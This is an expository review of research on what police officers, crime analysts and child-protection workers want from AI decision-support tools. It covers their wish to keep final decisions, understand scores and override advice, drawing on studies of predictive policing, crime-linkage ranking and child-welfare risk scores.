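# What human operators need from AI decision support: autonomy, transparency and override

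## Decision support and the people who use it

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, score, ranking or recommendation and leaves the formal decision to that person. Police forces use it to plan patrols, child-protection agencies use it to sort reports of abuse, and hospitals use it to identify patients in danger. The operator is the person who receives the output at work and makes or carries out the decision, such as a patrol officer, crime analyst, caseworker or doctor. Across these jobs, operators tend to ask for room for their own judgement, some understanding of what the system is doing, and the power to reject its advice. Whether having these things improves their decisions is a separate question that requires different evidence.

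### Three systems at work

Predictive policing covers forecasts about people and about places, as Muir and O'Connell (2025) explain in *Policing and Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch police ran a place-based system, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), from October 2015. Willems, in *CAS Crime anticipation system*, a presentation on its use in Amsterdam, describes a grid of 125-metre squares laid over the city map. Before CAS, planners had placed officers by "gut feeling" and ad hoc analysis. CAS produced a set of squares and times in which to expect crime. Police teams could then be extra active there but did not have to, according to the entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. After an evaluation, the police chose to phase CAS out from 1 December 2025, according to a later entry in the register. In Britain, by contrast, *UKRI Launch a £50m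 Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), from Science & Technology in Policing, sets out plans for an AI-powered, street-level map of knife crime, theft and other offences across England and Wales.

Officers of different ranks can each make part of the decision that follows from such a map. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, draw on ride-alongs with US officers during an experiment that assigned patrol cars to the predicted squares. An officer assigned this way is given the location and mainly decides what to do on arrival. If the forecast is wrong, people in the marked square get police attention they did nothing to attract, and people somewhere else go without a patrol they needed. These errors are unlikely to fall evenly because police data, as Muir and O'Connell point out, lean towards the people,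 places and incidents that the public reports or that officers happen to come across.

The second system produces a ranked list. A specialist unit of the UK's National Crime Agency looks for sexual offences against strangers that the same person may have committed. The national database holds around 37,000 cases, and many offenders leave no forensic trace, so analysts compare behaviour. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tool for this work called LATIS. The analyst enters one crime, the index offence, and LATIS ranks other crimes by the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that they are linked to it. Coloured cells beside each entry show how much each of five features contributed to the estimate, including similarity of method and distance between the crimes. The analyst chooses which candidates to examine further, checks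 their details in other databases, and judges whether the crimes are linked. A missed link can leave a serial offender free to attack someone else, while a false link sends detectives after a series that does not exist and may put someone under suspicion for crimes they did not commit.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score on child-protection referrals since August 2016. Its call workers could already see hundreds of data elements about a family, far more than anyone can read systematically during a call, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the score as a way to reduce them to one number. The county's page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes that number as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will come to harm within two years, but the prediction is narrower. Grimon and Mills (2025), who studied a similar tool in a Colorado county in *Better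 Together?*, explain that such models estimate the chance that the agency will remove the child from home, a proxy for serious danger. The scores run from 1 to 20, and the scale is far from linear. In Colorado, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a 15 meant 14 percent and a 20 meant 48 percent. Someone who read 15 out of 20 as a three-in-four chance would overestimate the risk by a factor of about five. The Colorado workers knew that the scale was uneven, but they seem to have discussed only the score in their meetings.

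They decide whether to send an investigator. *Sibyl* (2021), which also covers a Colorado county, reports that the team's discussion takes one to two minutes. If the team wrongly closes a referral, a child stays in danger, and the family may never learn that anyone called. If it wrongly opens one, the family bears the strain of an investigation, a burden that Allegheny County itself recognises, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). An error affects the operator later, through blame or a legal duty to answer for the decision.

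### Automated decisions, drafts and rankings

An automated decision takes effect without anyone judging the case, while decision support involves a person, whose role varies a good deal. Allegheny County marks its highest-scoring referrals for "auto screen-in", but the mark only sets a default that staff may override, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default in only 61 percent of marked cases. Still, a default favors one choice, and a worker who overrides it has to be willing to take responsibility for doing so.

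Software that only drafts, transcribes or redacts text gives no advice, but it can still influence a decision through what it includes or leaves out. Bedfordshire Police use one program for the clerical work of removing personal data from documents before they go to prosecutors, and Muir and O'Connell report that one officer finished an 800-page document in an hour instead of fifteen. The force also uses software to compile the reports that a chief officer needs before authorising the deployment of firearms or directed surveillance, a job that used to take an officer four hours and now takes a minute. Such a report need not recommend anything, but it supplies most of the information the chief officer uses to decide.

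West Midlands Police showed how badly this can go. In November 2025 the force wanted to keep fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham, and part of its case came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose writing assistant. Karanasios and Iannacci (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, recount that the material included trouble at an earlier match against West Ham United that never took place. Senior officers repeated the false claims in safety meetings and then in evidence to Members of Parliament. Copilot had not ranked the fans or scored them. It supplied a "fact", nobody looked it up, and the decision leaned on it. (Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine's output in place of their own search for evidence.)

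Analysts decide about each crime on a ranked list, but the model selects which crimes they see, and the order affects how they examine them. The full LATIS output can run to millions of rows, and analysts told Woodhams and colleagues that they typically examine a subset of the highest-ranked crimes. The evaluation therefore displayed only the top 20. Eye-tracking showed that analysts stopped looking at the probabilities for crimes lower on this list, although they continued to check distance and similarity of method. The researchers had also chosen index offences with at least one linked crime in the top 20. If that crime had been ranked 200th, no analyst in the study could have found it from that screen.

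### Discretion, and why rules run out

Discretion is the freedom that law or an employer leaves an operator to decide individual cases. In the classic account, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969) described police officers, teachers and lower-court judges as "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal with citizens face to face, have considerable independence and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. They work with too little time and information, often under threat, and face conflicting expectations. An officer who breaks up a bar fight may arrest both men because there is no time to find out who started it. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) concluded that thousands of such choices add up to the policy that citizens actually get, whatever the legislature wrote. Crime analysts fit the description only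 loosely, since they rarely meet the public, but they have the same kind of latitude over individual cases.

Lipsky gives three reasons why better rules cannot eliminate public servants' discretion. First, there were already too many rules to follow. Welfare regulations were encyclopedic and kept changing, and the criminal law was so detailed that no officer could make an arrest for every infraction seen in a day's work. Staff had to choose which rules to apply, so adding more did not reduce their discretion. Second, some situations, such as hostile encounters in the street, are too complicated to cover with set instructions. Third, people want more than uniformity from public servants. They want a sentence to fit the offender and a teacher to notice the particular child, which requires observation that no rule-writer could do in advance.

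When legislators try to remove discretion, it tends to reappear elsewhere. New York State once set a mandatory life sentence for dealing drugs, and the law caught addicts on methadone who occasionally sold a dose. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, began to charge them with lesser crimes whose penalties he thought fair. Lipsky also describes a case in which discretion did harm. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects by race with a rule that applicants would be offered places only in the projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to look after their traditional clients, elderly poor whites, told them how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Officials used the same sort of discretion in both cases, but applicants in Boston had good reason to want it limited.

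A predictive model is a very long general rule. It applies the same weights to every case and cannot account for facts outside its inputs. The Colorado tool used several hundred features of a family's history but not the allegation that had just come in, because the text of the call never reached the servers on which the model ran. Grimon and Mills illustrate the consequences with two examples from the workers' training. If a child has no history but there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation, whatever the score. A child with a long history probably scores high, but if the new allegation does not legally amount to abuse or neglect, the team should leave the family alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites the researchers Alkhatib and Bernstein on a related difference. A person can think about a novel case while it is still open, whereas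 an algorithm can improve only afterwards, through new data.

Using discretion also places a burden on the person who exercises it, and recent work treats it as something to ration. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, 2026) models a caseworker who can override official priorities over a fixed period and wants to do the most good. The best policy is to override only when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold, which depends on the caseworker's current state. For a broad class of distributions, the override rate depends on the shape of the distribution of possible improvements, not on their size. Roughly, if every improvement doubles, the threshold doubles too, and the same share of cases exceeds it. In the data, overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The neediest cases are unlikely to be concentrated on Mondays, so some of this probably reflects the worker's calendar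 more than the client's situation.

### Wanting, accepting and benefiting

Operators may want a feature such as an explanation of why a family scored 18. The explanation may also make them more willing to use the system, and it may lead them to better choices about which families to visit. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, but arguments about AI at work often assume that operators will benefit from a feature because they want it.

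Interviews and focus groups are good ways to find out what people want and why. Before building LATIS, its developers held focus groups in which analysts asked for an automated tool, for transparency about its predictions, and to remain the final decision-makers. These discussions are solid evidence of what the analysts wanted, but they cannot show how the analysts would behave when using the tool, partly because people do not observe themselves well while they work. Woodhams and colleagues therefore added eye-tracking and recorded mouse clicks.

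Surveys can show how common a view is and whether users accept a system, provided enough of the right people answer. Muir and O'Connell wrote to the chief information officers of 43 police forces and got nine replies, so they did not calculate percentages. A process evaluation published by Allegheny County (2019) found that 60 percent of the call screeners surveyed thought the tool was easy to use, but only half were confident that it assessed risk accurately. The doubters worried that it could not consider a family's particular circumstances, such as services that were already helping.

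Users can also accept a tool that is faulty. The six analysts who tried LATIS rated it highly for ease of use and gave it mixed ratings for usefulness, and their ratings rose from session to session although the tool had not changed. During these sessions, one of its charts displayed wrong data. The analysts reported the error and the researchers discarded the results for that chart, but the analysts' overall view of the tool was still positive. The study's research questions covered experience, attention and working method, but not accuracy.

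Vignette experiments provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. Researchers give participants written cases and randomly vary one thing, such as whether an explanation comes with the score. Any systematic difference in trust, or in willingness to follow the advice, is then an effect of the explanation. If the researchers know the right answer to each case, they can also measure accuracy. The weakness is that participants don't have other referrals waiting or a real child to worry about, and Grimon and Mills caution that findings from online experiments may not carry over to complex social-policy work.

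Field data record what operators did on the job, but on their own they seldom show whether the operators were right. The 61 percent figure from Allegheny County, for example, does not show whether staff were wise to depart from the default in the other 39 percent. Comparing outcomes before and after a system is introduced is better, though much else may change in the meantime. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) partly addressed this problem by using as a comparison group a legal category of referrals that Pennsylvania requires to be investigated. The score could not affect the decision to investigate those referrals, so their trend gave some idea of what would have happened without it.

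Random assignment in live work gives the strongest evidence of benefit, but it is rare. The Colorado trial, which covered 4,681 children over 17 months, randomly assigned whether the screening team could see the score for each household. Grimon and Mills took their outcomes from hospital records, which is a strength because removals depend partly on the agency's own choices. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent among children whose teams could see the score. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The overall rate of investigation did not change.

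The workers in that trial kept full discretion, used the tool voluntarily and received no explanation of the scores. So a system can improve decisions without explanations, even though operators commonly request them. The trial did not test whether explanations help, since no group received them. It also did not isolate the value of discretion, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the score alone decided. The study's conclusion that workers with the score would outperform the score alone rests on statistical estimates.

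## What police officers and analysts say they need

Most of what researchers know about police officers' needs from AI comes from interviews and workshops with five to 40 people at a time. Brännström, García Laredo and colleagues worked with 39 police instructors in Catalonia and Sweden for *Trustworthy AI and Mixed Reality in Police Interventions* (2026). They concluded that officers value the information AI can supply, but want to keep their autonomy, understand how the system behaves and be able to override its suggestions. Autonomy here means an officer's real freedom to judge a situation and act on that judgement. The conclusion is plausible, though the study supports some parts of it better than others.

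### A vehicle stop with the headsets switched off

Twenty instructors took part in the study at the Police School of Catalonia in October 2023, and nineteen at Umeå University in Sweden in February 2024. The Catalan instructors had served for 15 years on average and the Swedish instructors for almost 20. The study began with two workshops. In the first, short videos introduced the seven principles of the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and accountability, and the officers then discussed a policing case in a card game. In the second, they tried Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view. They followed virtual arrows that the researchers had placed on floors and walls, and practised moving virtual objects.

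Officers then did a standard training exercise in pairs, stopping a car whose driver, a role player, was supposedly a wanted suspect. If they ordered the driver out from a distance, the driver tried to hide a knife under the car. Some officers gave commands from behind cover, while others closed in and made the arrest by hand. They wore the headsets throughout, but the researchers had switched the devices off because the aim was only to let officers feel what it is like to work in one. The officers therefore had to imagine the working system when they later assessed it, and they had not experienced distracting displays or false alerts during the stop.

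Officers answered an 18-item questionnaire about what they expected of a "SmartDigitalCompanion", including whether they would understand why it had made a decision, whether they could easily tell when it was giving the wrong indications, and whether they would normally follow it when they were unsure how to proceed. Their answers were generally favourable on usefulness, ease of use and trust, but they were predicting their own behaviour with a product that does not exist. None of the items measured how much an officer cares about autonomy or override.

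The researchers also compared the answers by age, sex and length of service. They made 162 comparisons, covering 18 items, three traits and three groupings (each country, then both together). At the usual 5 percent threshold, about eight would look significant by chance, and the paper lists 19 significant differences. Only one appeared in both countries, between men's and women's expectations of how easy the system would be to learn.

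The officers' comments on printed drawings of the interface are a better guide to what they want. Most of the comments in the paper are requests for information. Officers wanted to know how many people were in the car, whether there were weapons in it, whether it was stolen and who owned it. Several Catalan officers hoped for thermal sensors that could detect passengers, or for face recognition that could compare the driver with a photo of the owner. The Swedish officers' comments were more about limits. One officer wanted "no information until I want it", no distractions while the suspect was still moving, and a physical button to turn the display on and off. Some earlier evidence supports that officer's view. Brännström and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Engelbrecht and Lukosch in which an augmented-reality display showed experienced officers what they already knew and made them less attentive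 to the scene.

These comments are good evidence that officers want to control when information reaches them. They are weaker evidence about override, since no officer asks in the printed comments for a way to reject a recommendation, and the button is the closest request. The researchers call for an override function, and for the system to show how confident it is, in their discussion of the findings. The first workshop may also have shaped the answers, because the officers had heard about human oversight and transparency shortly before the researchers asked what they wanted. The researchers took care not to steer the discussion, but they had no comparison group that skipped the workshop.

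Brännström and colleagues then sorted the requested features by risk and sketched three versions of an imaginary system. GUARDIAN shows facts about the vehicle, the traffic and the likely arrival time of backup, and gives no alerts. GUARDIAN+ adds criminal records, detects passengers and hidden objects, draws boxes around people, and gives written warnings that officers have to check for themselves. GUARDIAN++ adds face recognition, weapon detection and estimates of stress, with sounds and flashing signals meant to prompt an immediate reaction. The researchers rated each version from 0 to 2 on fifteen questions about trustworthiness, giving totals of 26, 20 and 7 out of 30. Two of the questions are directly about override, one on how easily officers can switch the system off and the other on whether they can contest its output, and the ratings on both fall from 2 to 1 to 0.

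These are the researchers' own judgements about software that nobody has built, but they show that some of the things officers want conflict. Weapon detection is an obvious request, but it belongs to the version of the software that leaves the officer the least room to judge. If a signal flashes to warn that the driver has a gun, the officer can in principle ignore it, but may have only a second to decide whether it is right. Officers who want such warnings have to either accept some loss of autonomy or settle for a display they have to check themselves.

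### Accuracy, doubt and distressing material

Investigators at a desk usually have more time than officers at a roadside, but far more material to review. In *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve criminal investigators from three teams in an unnamed UK agency, for which the researchers were building a tool to flag criminal activity. The interviewers could take notes but not record, so the paper's "quotations" are their summaries, with some parts redacted. Two researchers separately extracted requirements from the notes. After removing duplicates and anything outside the project's scope, they had 827 requirements.

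That number is less solid than it sounds. It counts distinct items in the notes and does not show how many investigators wanted each one. The two researchers also agreed only moderately at first. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance, were between 0.42 and 0.52 for the first three interviews and 0.62 or higher for the rest. The functions the investigators wanted are confidential, so the published findings mainly concern general qualities such as accuracy and adaptability. Several of these findings rest on a remark by one person.

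Accuracy ranked above speed, although investigators worried about speed because an urgent inquiry may have to wait for a result. One investigator preferred a slower, more accurate tool, and described accuracy as understanding context the way a person can. Developers usually measure accuracy differently, as the share of items a model labels correctly. A tool could label nearly everything correctly and still fail this investigator on the few items whose meaning depends on context, which may well be the ones that matter.

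Another investigator wanted the tool to indicate when a result was uncertain. Nowack and colleagues suggest giving a confidence score with each result, either as a number from 0 to 1 or as a phrase from the "probability yardstick" that intelligence analysts use, which runs from "remote chance" to "almost certain". A low score would still be useful, because it would prompt the investigator to check other sources before deciding. This only works if the scores are accurate, so that results with a score of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. The investigator also wanted a summary report explaining the tool's decisions, and said that trust in the tool would come only from using it. That is sensible, and it is also a reason for caution about what all twelve interviewees said before they had used the tool.

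The notes from two interviews list ease of use, rather than accuracy, as the most important quality. An investigator who finds a tool awkward may stop using it before its accuracy can help. The investigators also wanted the tool to keep up with changes in offenders' methods and in government guidance. A model that was accurate when it was trained can become less accurate as these change, even if no one alters it.

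These investigators handle some distressing material, and repeated exposure can harm them. One investigator hoped that the tool would reduce the psychological strain and the amount of data people process by hand. This need is important, though only one set of notes supports it. Several investigators also insisted that a person should look at the tool's results and assess them, but people who check everything will see as much distressing material as before. The tool can reduce their exposure only if they leave some material unchecked, so the agency has to decide how many missed crimes it would accept in exchange.

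False alarms are a similar problem. One investigator said that an existing tool identified the right things but also produced many false positives, and that no automated tool had yet matched manual interpretation. In their own design, Nowack and colleagues trained several models for the same category of crime, so that one model might catch a case that another missed. If a flag from any one model is enough, this will find more crimes but also give investigators more false alarms to clear.

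### Less searching and less typing

Much of what officers ask for has little to do with prediction. For *Beyond Use-Cases* (2024), Kearney, Hron and colleagues interviewed 40 Police Scotland employees between July and September 2023: 15 operational officers, 20 people who work with data (nine of them officers) and five leaders. They asked participants to imagine the next five to ten years if technology met, exceeded or failed their expectations, and they interviewed leaders separately so that officers would speak more freely. Hardly anyone wanted crime maps or risk scores, and the few who wanted prediction hoped it would help allocate resources and plan routes.

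Participants often wanted things that existing software could already do. One said it would be impressive to type in a name and date of birth and get a person's criminal, custody and vulnerability records on one screen. Police Scotland was formed in 2013 from eight regional forces, and its staff still had to move between separate databases. Some searched for people in the vulnerable persons database because it was quicker than the crime database meant for the purpose, even though the results could be less relevant. Another participant wanted a map of street cameras, because officers can spend weeks looking for footage in an area and then not record where the cameras are.

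Removing personal data from documents is another such task. The 2023 Policing Productivity Review, which Muir and O'Connell cite, estimated that officers and staff spend about 770,000 hours doing this by hand, and that software could free at least 618,000 of those hours. Police Scotland's officers were less sure that such savings would last. One asked whether officers would have to double-check the quality of a report drafted by a system.

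American officers raised the same worry about video. For *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed five serving officers from different agencies in Virginia, with between seven and 22 years of experience, about using footage from patrol robots. An officer might already search three or four hours of footage for 15 seconds that matter, afraid to blink, and four of the five said they fast-forward at eight or sixteen times normal speed. Finding out whether useful footage exists can mean logging in to six or seven systems. All five preferred modest, accurate help to more ambitious automation, because automation may only replace watching footage with checking results.

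They also disagreed about which events should trigger an alert. Before the interviews, the five had rated 40 kinds of event for importance and urgency on a seven-point scale. They largely agreed about emergencies such as shootings, but their ratings varied widely for events of moderate priority, such as illegal parking, jaywalking and harassment. In the interviews they said the need for an alert depends on staffing, local policy and whether anyone has to respond at once. Skateboarding, for example, might not justify an alert but could matter in a later investigation. With only five raters, the average ratings mean little. Still, if five officers in one state disagree this much, a single national setting for alerts is unlikely to suit them all.

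### What an explanation is for

A system is transparent to operators when they have what they need to understand and check its output. A parked van may be there for a delivery or a burglary, so a "suspicious vehicle" label doesn't help much unless the officer can see what prompted it. One of the five Virginia officers said of a tool that detects things quickly, "I need to know why it thinks this is evidence." Officers have to justify their evidence in court, and two of the five worried that results nobody could explain might be inadmissible.

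An operational officer in Scotland had a different complaint. When Police Scotland moved to a local policing model, officers entered figures into what the officer called a "mysterious calculator", which returned the exact number of officers each subdivision should have. The result made sense on paper but not in practice. The officer reported directly to the divisional commander, who didn't know how the calculator worked either. The officer came to suspect that commanders were deliberately kept from understanding the calculation because they would have fought it. The officer wanted to know how the tool worked in general, in order to argue with the people who had adopted it. An explanation of a single output, such as why one video clip was flagged, would not have helped with that.

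Other participants in the same study thought that officers should know less about how tools are designed and should instead be shown how a tool makes their work easier. *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (2024), a Dutch study partly funded by the Netherlands Police, gives this view some support. It found that police employees who used a text classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, cared a great deal about whether an explanation was usable and useful, and less about whether it was interpretable and understandable. These employees were commenting on a tool they had used, so their opinions have an advantage over the Catalan and Swedish officers' expectations of an imaginary one.

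The two findings may be consistent. Someone sorting documents can often check a label by reading the text, so an explanation is useful mainly if it speeds up the reading, but a commander cannot check a staffing formula by looking at its answer. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025), from the innovation lab of the EU police agency Europol, makes the general point that the need for explanation varies greatly between uses, and between officers and the people a decision affects.

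That last difference matters for how one reads Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, a study from 2023 that concerns a separate kind of transparency. In February and March 2022 they interviewed ten people from UK police organisations and six from companies about the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government template with which public bodies can tell the public what their algorithms do. Most interviewees thought that the benefits of a carefully designed standard would outweigh the risks, although people who volunteer for such interviews may be unusually friendly to openness. They worried about paperwork, about criminals learning to exploit the tools, and about readers who would see an accuracy of 60 percent and think it poor. (Whether it is poor depends on how often officers are right without the tool.)

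Interviewees said little about the police as users of these tools. One saw value in explanations for internal users, and another expected suppliers of complex products to make clear to a force what adopting them would involve. The study is therefore not evidence that officers want explanations on their screens. A force can publish a full account of a tool even if the officer using it sees only a score.

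After their interviews, Zhou and colleagues built a video tool with written explanations from a language model and showed it to nine public-safety professionals. They reported less manual work and greater confidence with the explanations, but still worried about false alarms and privacy. This confidence is a good sign only if the explanations are right, because a fluent account of a false alarm could also make an officer more confident. Explanations do not always have this effect. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive system, explanations made no difference to trust.

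### Keeping the decision and carrying the blame

Officers in nearly all of these settings want a person to make the final decision. An operational officer in Scotland asked for simple tools that save time and "keep final decision making with officers". The Virginia officers said the same about video, and one of the UK investigators wanted to be able to make decisions manually, whatever the tool predicted. Crime analysts also asked for this in the focus groups that preceded the linkage tool LATIS.

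The Scottish officers feared formal or informal pressure to follow an AI suggestion against their own judgement, which would limit their autonomy even if they kept the formal right to decide. Such pressure can arise without an order. For example, if a supervisor asks for reasons only when an officer departs from the system, following it becomes the easier choice. Officers also feared that relying on new tools would erode their skills, leaving them less able over time to judge the AI's suggestions for themselves. One officer thought that leaders wanted a machine to step in so that the public would not suspect officers of bias, and said that this would look like a lack of trust in officers.

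In 2019 Police Scotland's emergency call controllers had to change from six categories of call to four. A participant said one of the new categories was too broad to show how urgent a call was, so controllers set priorities within it by hand and overrode the system's assignment of resources. The change had nothing to do with machine learning, but it shows that people want to be able to override a system because they can see differences between calls that it treats as the same. However, the controllers now do work that the categories were supposed to do for them.

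Officers want control partly because they may be blamed for mistakes. One Scottish officer asked who would have to explain in court if relying more on machines led to more mistakes. In this officer's experience, it was very difficult to hold developers accountable, so responsibility would fall on the officers who used the data or the bosses who signed off on it. Another said it would not be acceptable to blame the computer for a wrongful arrest. Participants wanted each tool's known limits to appear wherever its output informs a decision. For instance, a chart of crime trends should include a warning that its makers had tested it only on data from certain cities. Without such warnings, an officer could be responsible for an error they had no reason to suspect from what was on the screen.

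### Where the studies agree and where they part

The following table lists the needs that officers and analysts expressed and how much lies behind each of them.

| Stated need | Studies that report it | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes the final decision | Brännström and colleagues; Nowack and colleagues; Kearney and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | The most widely shared wish, across four countries |
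| Reasons for the output | Nowack and colleagues; Kearney and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Strong where officers must defend the result; weaker among the Dutch users |
| A way to reject advice or decide by hand | Brännström and colleagues; Nowack and colleagues | Few direct statements by officers |
| Accuracy and few false alarms | Nowack and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Common, but "accuracy" has more than one meaning |
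| Notice of doubt and of known limits | Nowack and colleagues; Kearney and colleagues | Specific requests from a few people |
| Ease of use and fewer separate systems | Nowack and colleagues; Kearney and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* | Consistent across very different tasks |
| Less repetitive work | Nowack and colleagues; Kearney and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Consistent, with doubts about the time that checking would take |
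| Less exposure to distressing material | Nowack and colleagues | One interview |

Override is the least well documented of the three main wishes, probably more because of the research method than a lack of interest. People who haven't used a system have never had to reject its advice, and few would think to ask for a procedure for doing so. They are more likely to say that the decision should stay with them, which implies override but leaves open practical questions, such as whether an officer must give a reason or get a supervisor's approval.

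Officers differ more in their enthusiasm. Dempsey, Brunet and Dubljević (2023), in *Exploring and Understanding Law Enforcement’s Relationship with Technology*, interviewed 20 law enforcement professionals in North Carolina between November 2021 and March 2022. Half had a positive view of AI, 40 percent were ambivalent and 10 percent were negative. Five interviewees needed the interviewer to explain what AI meant, so some of these opinions were very new. Gunshot detectors gave officers something more definite to judge. Three praised them for speeding up responses and saving lives, while three others said they had no effect on crime, cost too much or did not work in rural areas. One of the sceptics about AI in general thought nothing could replace going out and talking to somebody.

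A more recent survey found much more positive views of AI. In October 2025 Mark43, which sells public-safety software, surveyed 487 first responders in the United States and 49 policing professionals in Britain, according to the New Zealand Police Association's *Tech shift reshaping policing*. Mark43 says 93 percent of the American respondents would support their agency's use of AI to improve operations, and 79 percent of those in law enforcement thought human oversight of AI essential. The company has a commercial interest in the first figure. The wording also makes agreement easy, since few people oppose improving operations. A Scottish officer who wanted a single search screen and no crime forecasts could honestly have answered yes.

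Attitudes may nonetheless have become more favorable, since the North Carolina interviews ended some months before ChatGPT was released and many officers have since used such tools in their own lives. But the gap between 50 and 93 percent does not measure that change, because the two studies asked different questions of different kinds of people. The figure for oversight is more useful because it comes from a larger group than all the interviews combined and is consistent with them. However, respondents could have understood oversight to mean anything from an officer checking every alert to a committee meeting once a year.

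Officers and analysts disagree about how quickly they need information, mostly because their tasks differ. An investigator reviewing a large body of data can wait for a better answer, but an officer at a vehicle stop needs a warning about a weapon before the driver reaches for it. Yet one officer, with the vehicle stop fresh in mind, asked for no information at all while the suspect was moving. That officer had little attention to spare, and faster delivery would have made matters worse.

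Willingness to give feedback also varies. Two of the UK investigators said they would gladly spend time helping to improve the tool, one of them by explaining why they had changed a result. Nowack and colleagues' design relies on this willingness, since it uses investigators' corrections to help retrain the models. Officers in Scotland had less reason to give feedback. One described a national form with a misleading section that led officers to answer the wrong question. They had reported it several times, but nothing had changed. Officers there also changed jobs so quickly that, in their leaders' view, many treated data entry as box-ticking. The two investigators were talking about a future tool with its designers in front of them, and they might be less willing to help after a year of making corrections without visible results.

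### Whom the studies leave out

Senior and specialised staff are over-represented. The Catalan and Swedish participants were all instructors. In North Carolina the researchers recruited first through university courses for police managers and then through those participants' contacts. In the resulting group, 85 percent had at least ten years of service and 55 percent supervised others. Half of the Police Scotland participants worked with data, partly because the force's data strategy team handled recruitment. Only one in six of the officers interviewed there was a woman, half the share the researchers had aimed for, because police work took priority over interviews.

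The studies include almost no new recruits, who may need different things. An officer with 20 years of experience can compare a prediction with many remembered cases, and naturally wants room to do so. A first-year officer has fewer cases to draw on, and might prefer firmer guidance or a fuller explanation. The studies also include few people who regularly act on predictions. Of the main studies, only the Dutch one deals specifically with people using an AI tool already in operation. Serving officers are hard to recruit for studies, so some researchers study substitutes. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment on explanations in predictive policing, used retired officers and members of the public.

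Police Scotland could also review the results before publication, and it asked for changes that Kearney and colleagues describe as minor and without effect on their findings. They found participants frank and often critical, and the story of the mysterious calculator supports this.

The largest omission is the people the police stop, search, arrest or protect. Kearney et al. and Zilka et al. both state that they did not interview the public and that others need to. This matters because officers and citizens can want different things from the same feature. A short explanation may satisfy an officer who wants to act quickly, but a driver the system has marked as suspicious would want to know what data it used and how to correct them.

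## What workers in child protection and medicine say they need

Most of the police officers in these interviews had never used the systems they were discussing. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County had used their risk score for about five years when researchers spent nearly 38 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that these workers wanted much the same things as the police, but their requests were more specific because they knew where the tool hindered their work.

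### Guessing the score

Workers remembered some brief training, years earlier, in how to run the tool and view the score. Few recalled being told which facts about a family affected the score or how much each fact counted. The screen showed only a number, or a message that either made an investigation mandatory or closed the referral. The county publishes documents about the model on its website, but the tool's designers and administrators deliberately told staff little because they feared that screeners who understood the model would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

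So the screeners tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored families. They bet informally on what a family's score would be. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected the score. One participant was wary of entering too many allegation types in case they raised the score unfairly, which is a mild form of the gaming that the secrecy was meant to prevent.

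Many of the workers' guesses were right. Repeated referrals and a very young child did raise the score. But workers also believed that more people in a report meant a higher score, when the model gives the number of children a negative weight. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then re-ran a case with new allegations of neglect and drug use and watched the score rise. The model had included broad categories of allegation since 2018. These mistakes matter because workers acted on their guesses. A screener who thinks a high score comes from feuding parents reporting each other will discount it, even if it is high for some other reason.

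One screener asked to see the top three factors behind each score. Others wanted to know how much each person in the report contributed to it, and one wondered whether dead relatives counted. Several wanted to change an input and see how the score changed. They particularly wanted help with scores from about 10 to 14. Supervisors used the score mainly when they were undecided, but a mid-range score without reasons didn't help them decide, and workers generally ignored it.

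Workers also wanted someone to listen to their feedback. Staff who overrode a mandatory investigation had to write down why, and an analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings. Some staff had stopped using these written reasons to give feedback because the replies mostly explained why the score was right. Some workers said they had followed high scores against their own judgement to avoid being accused of not using the tool.

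Child protection screeners who reviewed mock-ups of explanation screens for *Sibyl* thought that some showed too much information for a decision made during a call and would be better for training or supervision. They also worried about a screen of similar past cases, because their profession discourages judging one family by what happened to another.

### Removal in two years or danger now

Another disagreement was about what the model predicts. In Allegheny County, the model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, while screeners are trying to find out whether the child is in danger now. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported for skipping school, whose family gets a high score because of its long history with public services. The score could be right about the next two years and the supervisor right that the report shows no immediate danger,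 so better explanations would not have resolved the disagreement.

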